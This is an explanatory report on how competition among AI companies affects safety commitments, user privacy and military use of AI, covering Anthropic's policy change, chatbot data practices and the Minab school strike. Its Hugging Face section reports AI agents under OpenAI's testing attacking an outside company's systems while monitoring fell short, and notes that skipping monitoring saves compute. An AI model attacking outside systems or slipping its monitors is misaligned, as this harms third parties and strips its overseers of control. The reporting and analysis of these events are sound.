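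Anthropic's explanations fit this reading. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." A company might rather blame its rivals than its own wish for revenue, but this admission was damaging for one that recruits staff on its reputation for safety.

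Competition was not the only reason. In its post on the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might not be able to provide some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

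A company without rivals would have faced the same technical problems, but it could have kept its promise by waiting until someone solved them. Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage mainly because others carry on. So the decision probably wouldn't have been made without rivalry, though rivalry wasn't the only cause.

Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that other companies' models carry a 4% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's would add one percentage point. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls from 5% to 4%, unless its absence makes the other models more dangerous. The pause would raise the total risk only if that effect were larger than one point. But five companies could each use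 this argument to justify adding one point, and together they would add five.

Anthropic's rules partly account for this. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, and the report must explain how the comparison with rivals affected the decision. The new policy also requires a public risk report every three to six months and, in some cases, an outside review.

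Critics of the change worry most about its effect on safety promises in general. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. But Anthropic has so far changed what it would do in a future emergency more than what it does today. It says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and that the situation in which it would have to pause alone "has not yet arisen".

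### Shorter tests and smaller teams

The public evidence on testing is weaker. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Competition grew over the same period, but OpenAI was also moving towards automated tests, which can save time without being less thorough. A small update may also need less checking than a big one. Showing that rivalry was the cause would take more specific evidence, such as a manager bringing a release forward because of a competitor's launch and testers dropping planned tests to meet the new date.

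In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, apparently for a reason other than competition. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished its latest round three days late, and says that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That is plausible, since a short deadline can make testers repeat easy tests instead of designing better ones.

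A change that looks more suspicious came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Anthropic first applied the standard to its models that same month. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded use of a model by tricking its safeguards than through a theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The timing suggests that a product launch might have influenced the change. Even if it did, a company with no rivals would also have wanted to sell its new model, so this would be evidence of the influence of profit more than of competition.

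*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Constantin's article described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing. Competing for investors is part of the commercial race, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI made the change to keep up with a rival, or that its assessments have become worse.

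### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who worry about the commercial race can readily cite this case, because a leading company lost control of its own product and an outsider was harmed.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but that OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. It said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's investigation found that its monitoring had been inadequate and that the agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time to work on a task that might be impossible. The models also lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products because they were undergoing internal tests.

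OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was lacking because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Rivalry is not among the reported causes, and a developer with no competitors could have made the same mistake.

The incident can be connected to the race in two indirect ways. One is through the computing power that monitoring requires. OpenAI's new monitoring needs roughly 20% more, so a training run that takes 100 days without it would take about 120 days with it on the same chips. A rival that skips the monitoring could finish almost three weeks earlier, which gives companies a motive to skip it. But the figure is for a system OpenAI introduced after the incident, and Pachocki did not say that the company had left monitoring off to save time or money.

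Competition may also make companies improve their models faster than they can learn what the models can do. If so, the race is partly why companies underestimate their models. This explanation seems more promising, but it needs evidence that OpenAI would have gone more slowly without rivals.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They could not have settled whether OpenAI cut back on safety because of its rivals, since that period excludes the earlier decisions about staffing, schedules and monitoring where commercial pressure would be most likely to show up.

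Comparing OpenAI with its competitors doesn't show whether competition is to blame either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That makes it less likely that OpenAI was unusually reckless, but it is equally consistent with the technical problem being hard for everyone and with the race making everyone careless.

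OpenAI's response counts against a simple race to the bottom. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training to prepare models for release, put its largest frontier training run on hold, and required the new monitoring for trial-and-error training of its most capable models. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have looked for a less disruptive response, although OpenAI took these steps only after a public embarrassment.

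### What insiders say

A week after OpenAI accepted responsibility, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July. About a month later, Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* put the number at nearly 1,400. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

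These people know their companies well, and some of them have the authority to slow their own company's work. Their request for a government's help suggests that they see serious disadvantages in slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back.

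But the letter is weak evidence that companies have already cut back on safety. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories want tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Someone could sign because AI is improving quickly, without believing that their employer has skipped any safety tests.

Amodei connects the danger to competition more directly. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned about commercial incentives and argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of that advantage.

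Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and uses OpenAI's incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Slowing every company down could also protect those already in front, and Platformer reports that investors have accused the industry of seeking rules for that purpose. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, especially since he says the criticism applies to Anthropic too. But he describes what commercial incentives can do, and gives no example of a company dropping a safeguard because of a rival.

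Companies may also have a legal reason not to slow down together. Felstead explains that competitors who agree to restrict their output could attract attention from antitrust authorities, and that even an unfounded fear of this may deter companies from agreeing. So the lack of a joint slowdown does not prove that the companies would all rather race.

### Evidence for a race to the top

Competition can also make companies safer. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He still calls the race to the bottom "very real", and sees this pressure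 as a way to counteract it.

The best-documented example is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Some companies also copied its use of automatic filters to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

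Like the evidence on testing times, this evidence shows that one thing followed another, but not that the first caused the second. OpenAI might have written a framework anyway, since people were already calling for a pause in AI development that year. And if companies do copy one another's promises, they may copy the weaker ones too. OpenAI introduced its clause about rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic made some of its own commitments depend on rivals ten months later. Nobody has shown that Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI, but if imitation explains the earlier improvement, it could also explain this change.

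More recently, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the incident. Platformer notes that the company had no legal duty to publish so much about it, and calls the researchers' access an additional voluntary step. METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and published a 91-page analysis. It corrected a widespread misunderstanding of the agents' motives and made the incident look worse. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed in September, with six more reports of worrying behaviour by the company's models. That month, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

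This looks like a race to the top, with each company becoming more open as its rival does. It could also be a shared reaction to a frightening event, which is closer to how Amodei explains Anthropic's promise. OpenAI still kept some control. It chose the dates the investigators could examine and, as Forlini notes, did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

Tests of how models behave are better evidence than companies' promises, and some exist for chatbots. Platformer describes a study in which the research group Transluce simulated 690,853 users in distress. Current models from the leading developers never explicitly endorsed suicide, whereas some earlier ones did in 2% or 3% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of chats, compared with about 6% for its newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety on these measures therefore improved while the companies kept competing. Platformer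 attributes the improvement to lawsuits, which fits the argument that liability restrains companies when victims can identify who harmed them. xAI's Grok 4.5 still reinforced delusions 36% of the time, so competing companies can make very different choices.

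## What does competition between AI companies do to people's privacy?

Competition gives AI companies several reasons to collect more personal data and keep it longer, and since 2025 some of the largest have changed their terms to allow this. But competition doesn't always work against privacy. Business customers get better privacy terms than the public, Europeans get better terms than Americans, and a few companies market privacy as their main selling point.

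### Why more data helps a company compete

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, and they are running short of it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers admit they have already collected as much English-language text from the web as they can, and that more websites now block the programs that collect it. A company's conversations with its own users give it text that its rivals can't get. Because these conversations are recent, they also show what people want from a chatbot now and where its answers fall short.

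Data about a particular person, such as their job, family and earlier questions, can also help a chatbot give that person more relevant answers. The user then has a reason to stay, because a rival's chatbot would not have this data. A company that sells advertising can use the same data to choose ads the user is more likely to click on.

Agents need the most data because they can't answer someone's mail or book a trip without access to that person's mailbox, calendar and accounts. In The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that agents need almost total access to a person's digital life. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but it does little to keep the message private if an agent on either phone reads it before encryption or after decryption.

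Each company also gains by asking for more when its rivals do. Suppose two assistants have a million users each, and one starts asking for access to people's mailboxes. It becomes more useful and attracts 150,000 of its rival's users, while 50,000 of its own leave because they mind. It now has 1.1 million users and the rival has 900,000. The rival can win back what it lost by asking for the same access. Both companies then have a million users again, plus the mailboxes, and the people who minded have nowhere to go. (These figures are invented.)

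If 150,000 people had minded and only 50,000 had been attracted, neither company would have asked. So competition reduces privacy only when the extra usefulness attracts more customers than the loss of privacy drives away. That is probably common, because people notice a better answer at once but rarely see what happens to their data. King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading the privacy policies people encounter would take hundreds of hours, and note that most people never change a default setting.

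Some of the loss also falls on people who never chose the product, which makes it an externality. A user's mailbox contains messages from other people. If a ChatGPT user connects their phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads the address book, including the details of people who don't use its services.

### One question about an illness

A delivery driver in Texas uses the free version of ChatGPT to ask whether he has to tell his employer about a second seizure. Under its *US privacy policy* (May 2026), OpenAI collects the question together with his account details, IP address, device and approximate location. The question reveals more than a web search for "epilepsy" would, because it also includes his work, his medical history and what he is afraid of. King and colleagues similarly note that a conversation can reveal how someone caught HIV as well as that they have it.

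Some smaller chatbots could send a user's question to another company immediately. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) compares what 20 chatbots send to third parties with their privacy policies. Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark sent the text of conversations in readable form to Microsoft Clarity, a tool for analysing how people use websites. Their policies each named some of the recipients but left out Clarity. DuckAI did not track its users, and it removed their IP addresses before forwarding their questions to the companies that run the models.

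OpenAI stores the driver's conversation until he deletes it. It then has 30 days to remove it, unless it needs the conversation for legal or security reasons, or has already separated it from his account for use in training. Other companies' terms differ. King and colleagues read 28 policies and related documents from six American developers, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The documents date from May 2025, but the study takes account of a change that Anthropic made later that year. The advertising column below gives the position in early December 2026, from Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*

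| Company | Trains on consumers' chats by default? | How long it keeps them | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Until the user deletes them, with exceptions | Ads below answers on the Free and Go plans |
| Google | Yes | 18 months by default, or three years if a human has reviewed them | None in the Gemini app; ads in AI answers in Search |
| Meta | Yes | No fixed limit | Chats help choose ads on Facebook and Instagram |
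| Microsoft | Yes | Not indefinitely | Ads in Copilot for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Five years, or 30 days for users who refuse training | None |
| Amazon | Apparently | Indefinitely | Sponsored products in shopping chats |

The driver can tell OpenAI not to train on his chats. If he doesn't, his question may help train a later model, and a person may read it. Google and OpenAI warn users about human reviewers. Journalists found that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta routinely saw identifying details, and the journalists could name at least one user from the chats they were shown. Of the six companies, only Microsoft said in the documents that it removes names, addresses and similar details from chats before training.

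Language models sometimes memorise personal details and repeat them. The chance that a model would repeat this particular question is probably small, but King and colleagues explain that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of a single piece of training data. Deleting the chat would not remove it from a model already trained on it. Even when users refuse training, Anthropic reserves the right to train its safety systems on conversations flagged for safety review (*Is my data used for model training?*, 2026).

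OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rule out ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, so the driver should not see an ad below his question. But a passing mention doesn't necessarily count. If he mentions his seizures next week while asking for a quiet place to spend a holiday, OpenAI may allow a hotel ad. Some American health businesses, including hospitals, insurers and medical testing services, can advertise on ChatGPT if OpenAI approves them.

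OpenAI may also use past chats and memories to choose ads when a user has personalised ads switched on, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. Zoltan reports that personalised ads are on by default where OpenAI offers them. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI also says it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. If it keeps to that, it won't sort the driver into a group of people with epilepsy, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

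Advertisers can also send OpenAI information about the driver. Zoltan's website tested American telehealth sites and found that OpenAI's tracking code sent the company the full web address of a page about erectile dysfunction. A clinic's page about seizures could reveal the driver's condition in the same way, even if he had never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

If the driver later crashed his van and someone sued him, his question might become evidence that he knew the risk. OpenAI may disclose personal data when the law requires it, or when it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken the law or its terms. Deleting the chat might not protect him. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, describes a May 2025 US federal court order requiring OpenAI to preserve consumers' ChatGPT data, including conversations they had deleted.

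Finally, the question could leak. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, a fault on 20 March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. A title alone might give the driver away. OpenAI also used to let search engines list conversations that users had shared with others, until a public backlash made it remove the feature.

### Have companies weakened their terms because of rivals?

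Until September 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the six developers that required a consumer's explicit agreement before training on their conversations. It then changed its terms and began keeping conversations for five years if the user allows training. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents training as the user's choice, while King and colleagues classify it as on by default, with a right to opt out. Both describe the same setting, but they disagree about how much a choice means when most people leave defaults alone.

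Anthropic was the last company to stop asking permission, and its stated reasons were to build more capable models and to get better at detecting scams and abuse. A company without rivals might want both, so those reasons don't show a race to the bottom, even though the change looks like part of one. Anthropic later named competition as a reason for withdrawing its safety pledge, which is better evidence of a race than anything it said about this change.

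Advertising has a more obvious link to money. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by 21 October advertisers in 89 countries could use the service. The company says the ads help pay for the Free and Go plans, which need expensive infrastructure. At the end of April it changed its policy so that it could share limited data with marketing partners to advertise its own products on other websites. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated comparison of the two versions, notes that the earlier policy ruled out "targeted advertising". An OpenAI spokesperson told *Adweek* that the shared data can include identifiers for a browser or device, but not conversations.

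PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reports that OpenAI's policy still states, "We don't 'sell' Personal Data". That may be legally correct, because some American states distinguish selling data from sharing it for targeted advertising, though the driver may find the difference hard to see.

Other companies decided against advertising. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, phased out its ads in late 2025, and Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of them. Google had no ads in its Gemini app in early December, but it was reportedly hiring someone to introduce them. This variety suggests that competition doesn't force every company to use the same business model. It may not last, however, because a company without ads needs other revenue.

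Some recent increases in data collection had more to do with safety than with rivalry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that Anthropic now requires some people to submit a selfie and a scan of a government ID. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that the company would keep everything users type into these highly capable models, and all the models' answers, for 30 days. This applied even to businesses whose contracts had promised that Anthropic would keep nothing.

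These measures complicate the case against the commercial race, because critics of the race want companies to monitor dangerous models closely and also to collect less data. A company that cut back its monitoring to keep up with a rival might improve its customers' privacy. Anthropic later partly resolved this conflict. In November it began letting business customers store the prompts and responses on their own servers, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

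### Whittaker's argument about surveillance

Whittaker (2024) thinks AI's demand for data is an old problem. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a speech to security researchers, traces it to decisions the US government made when the internet became a business.

In 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the commercial internet, and put no limits on how closely companies could watch their users. Advertisers pay more to reach people they know something about, so companies such as Google and Meta collected as much data about their users as they could. In the early 2010s, researchers showed that AI techniques from the 1980s worked far better with large amounts of data and computing power. The advertising companies already had both, so they hired the leading researchers and used AI in many ways, including to improve their ad targeting.

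Whittaker concludes that today's AI is "an extension of this surveillance business model". Competition to build bigger models gives companies a reason to collect still more data. The models can also produce new data by inferring things about people that nobody disclosed. If a system guesses from a driver's shopping and sleep patterns that he has epilepsy, it has created a kind of medical record, which may affect him even if the guess is wrong.

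In Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024), Whittaker said that training a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that she expected companies to recover the money by selling personal information. She said that Signal is a non-profit because a company in its position would probably come under pressure to weaken its privacy guarantees.

Her prediction has held up fairly well. Twenty months later OpenAI started showing ads, and it now uses conversations to choose them. It sells advertisers access to users' attention but keeps the conversations to itself, so it is not quite "selling personal information", though its ad business still depends on knowing about its users. The history she describes fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which began as an advertising company. Anthropic's refusal to carry ads shows that an AI company can at least try to support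 itself with subscriptions and business contracts.

One objection to Whittaker is that training on data differs from watching people. A company has to know who the driver is and keep track of what he does in order to watch him, but it can train a model with just a large number of conversations. The model learns from them how people describe seizures and what a helpful answer looks like. Nobody has to take an interest in the driver, and the company could delete his name before training without making the model worse.

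This is a good objection when it comes to training. It is weaker for the storage before training, because a court or a thief can use a stored conversation whatever the company meant to do with it. It does not apply to memory and personalised ads, which are valuable because they concern a particular person. As companies add these features, more of what they do with conversations fits Whittaker's description.

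### Privacy as a selling point

Competition can also protect privacy, if customers want it and can tell who provides it. King and colleagues list several companies that try to attract such customers. Apple does not train its AI on users' data. Proton keeps no record of conversations with its chatbot. Tinfoil runs models on secure hardware, so customers can verify that their data stays private. OpenAI and Google offer temporary chats, which they don't use for training and keep for a shorter time.

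So far this competition has not changed what the largest companies do with consumers' chats by default. The six developers in the study have most of the American market, and all appear to train on those chats unless the user objects. A privacy-minded company has to persuade people to give up a visible benefit, such as a more capable model, for a protection they will notice only if something goes wrong at another company.

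Business customers get better privacy protection than ordinary users. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on organisations' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, because businesses get by default a protection that ordinary users have to ask for or can't get at all. This system also shows that companies can offer a competitive product without training on everybody's conversations. They compete on privacy for business customers because those customers have lawyers who read the terms and enough money at stake to go elsewhere.

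However, a business contract protects the business and may not protect the person typing. If the driver had asked his question through a ChatGPT account supplied by his employer, OpenAI would not, by default, have trained on it. But the account's administrators, who work for the people he was unsure about telling, could have read it.

### What the law has changed

Data protection law already affects what companies do. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says that the company will ask for consent before using personal data to personalise ads, and OpenAI did not offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland when it introduced advertising there. Meta uses people's chats to choose ads in most of the world, but not in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The companies, their products and their rivals are much the same in all these places, so the law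 is the most likely reason for the difference.

Punishing a company for breaking the law has proved harder. Italy's data protection authority investigated OpenAI for more than a year before fining it €15 million. The authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It also accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 leak to the authority. The fine was the first for generative AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

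On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the rules (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). When a company operates in several countries, the GDPR normally lets one national authority take the lead, usually the one where the company has its main European office. OpenAI had no office in the European Union at the time of the leak, which made it harder to say which authority was responsible.

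The ruling therefore neither cleared OpenAI nor confirmed that it had done anything wrong. According to PPC Land, it exposes a structural weakness in European enforcement that legal scholars, regulators and privacy advocates have documented for years. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final action of its kind in Europe and reports that no such fine has survived.

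The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete personal data they had improperly used to train AI, along with the resulting algorithms. This penalty is harsher than many fines because it takes away what the company gained. But the commission had not imposed it on any large developer of language models when King and colleagues wrote in 2025.

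### Can loss of privacy be as bad as war?

King and colleagues draw on a distinction between two kinds of privacy harm: the discomfort of unwanted observation, and the harm done when somebody uses personal information against the person it describes. The driver might feel the first if he learned that a reviewer had read his question, and he would suffer the second if his employer found out about the question and dismissed him.

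Discomfort about privacy may affect hundreds of millions of people, but it is hard to see how any amount of it could equal a war. Losing a job, or suffering something comparable, because of what one typed to a chatbot is more serious. ChatGPT had about 700 million users in August 2025. If this happened to one in 100,000 of them each year, it would affect 7,000 people annually. That rate is invented, because nobody has measured the real one. Harm on this scale would be a good reason to regulate the companies, but a war between nuclear powers could kill millions.

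The comparison becomes closer when a government holds the information, because a government can imprison people as well as embarrass them. Whittaker's example is Jessica Burgess, a woman in Nebraska who helped her daughter to obtain an abortion. Meta gave the police the unencrypted Facebook messages that became key evidence against them both, and Burgess received a two-year prison sentence. Whittaker argues that companies will ultimately do what governments demand, whether a government is benevolent or not. (Governments can also buy some kinds of personal data without demanding anything.)

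On this view, privacy matters chiefly because losing it gives someone power over people. The worst outcome would be a government using companies' records to find and punish its opponents, which could be a catastrophe on the scale of a war. But that would require a repressive government as well as a commercial race. The race alone would mostly leave people with worse terms, more targeted ads and a greater risk of having their data exposed.

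The companies would still share the responsibility, because they decide how much data a government could find. A user who trusts today's authorities may not trust the next ones, and a conversation that Anthropic keeps for five years will outlast an American president's four-year term.

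## What harm has AI done in war so far?

AI has contributed to unintended civilian deaths. The best-documented case is the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed about 120 children. People made the original mistake, but the Maven system recommended the school as a target, and some staff relied on the software to detect errors that it missed.

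AI has also sped up thousands of strikes that hit their intended targets. It is much harder to say how many people died in those strikes because of AI.

### From sensor data to a strike

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, in that war, Maven collected radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, and combined them into one picture of the battlefield. For a given target, the system identified the unit best placed to strike and proposed a plan of attack, including which weapons to use. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Maven also generates targets by cross-referencing military databases with public information, and assesses the damage after a strike.

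Defense One describes the human process around the software. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets with the available weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for each unit. Maven shortens several of these steps, but American policy still requires a human to select every target.

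Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Desmarais in *AI on the battlefield* that an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target with nobody involved in the final decision. With a decision-support system, a person can still refuse to attack.

The value of that refusal depends on how much time the person has and what they can see. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, said that operators have very little time to check that each target is legitimate. An officer who has a minute to decide and sees only the record that the software used has little reason to refuse a strike. A decision-support system then works much like an autonomous weapon, even though a human approves every strike.

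### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 that first morning. Early reports gave a death toll of at least 175, but later counts are lower. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a United Nations figure of 157.

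The school building had once been part of a base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that gives the fullest account of how the building stayed on the target list. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as military.

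One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The military built the main database in the 1980s and still updates much of it by hand, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

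Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Work on the target list took minutes instead of hours, as it once had. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and the pace left less time for extra checks.

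Two other safeguards were weak or missing. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had lost about 90% of their staff in recent years, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school before the launch. The other safeguard, target vetting, is an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone vetted this target.

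A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Two people who know its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They may well be right about the contracts. But Palantir was able to build something close to the check that users had imagined, and did so only after the strike had killed the children. It added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies.

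### An inquiry without a published report

An independent investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded its findings on 13 July. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg story, says that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections. It was still unpublished on 26 November.

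American officials have not formally admitted the strike, but they have come close. President Trump first blamed Iran. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", according to Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*.

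The UN mission that Lotz describes published its findings on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". It had asked to meet American officials but got no reply.

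The public therefore knows about AI's role mostly from unnamed officials describing a report that outsiders haven't read. Some of those officials may prefer to blame a contractor's software, and Palantir has an interest in blaming the data.

### How much of it was due to AI?

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and an internet search would have turned up the school.

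Six months later, Bloomberg found that AI affected what happened after the original error. That finding doesn't contradict this account of the error itself. The table separates the reported failures by whether each would probably have happened without AI.

| Reported failure | Would it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as a military site | Yes, for years it did |
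| The analyst's note never reached the planners | Yes |
| Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site | Probably, after the staff cuts |
| Maven recommended the site for the first day | No, but planners could have chosen it themselves |
| Some staff relied on Maven to notice outdated records | No |
| The pace left too little time for checks | Perhaps, but AI made that pace much easier to reach |

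The last two failures are the strongest evidence against AI. American planners might still have bombed the school without Maven, since the school was already in their database. But with slower tools they would have needed more people or fewer targets, and either would have given someone a better chance of noticing the playground.

American forces have made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In August 2021 an American strike on misidentified people in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The legal-affairs site Lawfare cites the Afghan case to argue that AI in the targeting process is not the real problem. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, but that AI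 which simply copies existing procedures "can speed up that type of error".

Reports disagree about what Anthropic's language model, Claude, did inside Maven. The Decoder relays reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One says that it doesn't recommend targets directly and mainly helps people operate Maven's other parts, while Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. Claude's role matters because language models sometimes invent facts, as one did in the false report about a Chinese ship. In the reported error at Minab, people instead went on believing an old record.

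Minab may not be the only such case. The UN mission also attributed a strike on a sports centre to the United States, which Central Command denies. The Arms Control Association notes that news media found other destroyed civilian buildings, although the White House said every target was a legitimate military target. Without the targeting records, nobody outside the military can tell whether AI had any part in those strikes.

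### Gaza and Ukraine

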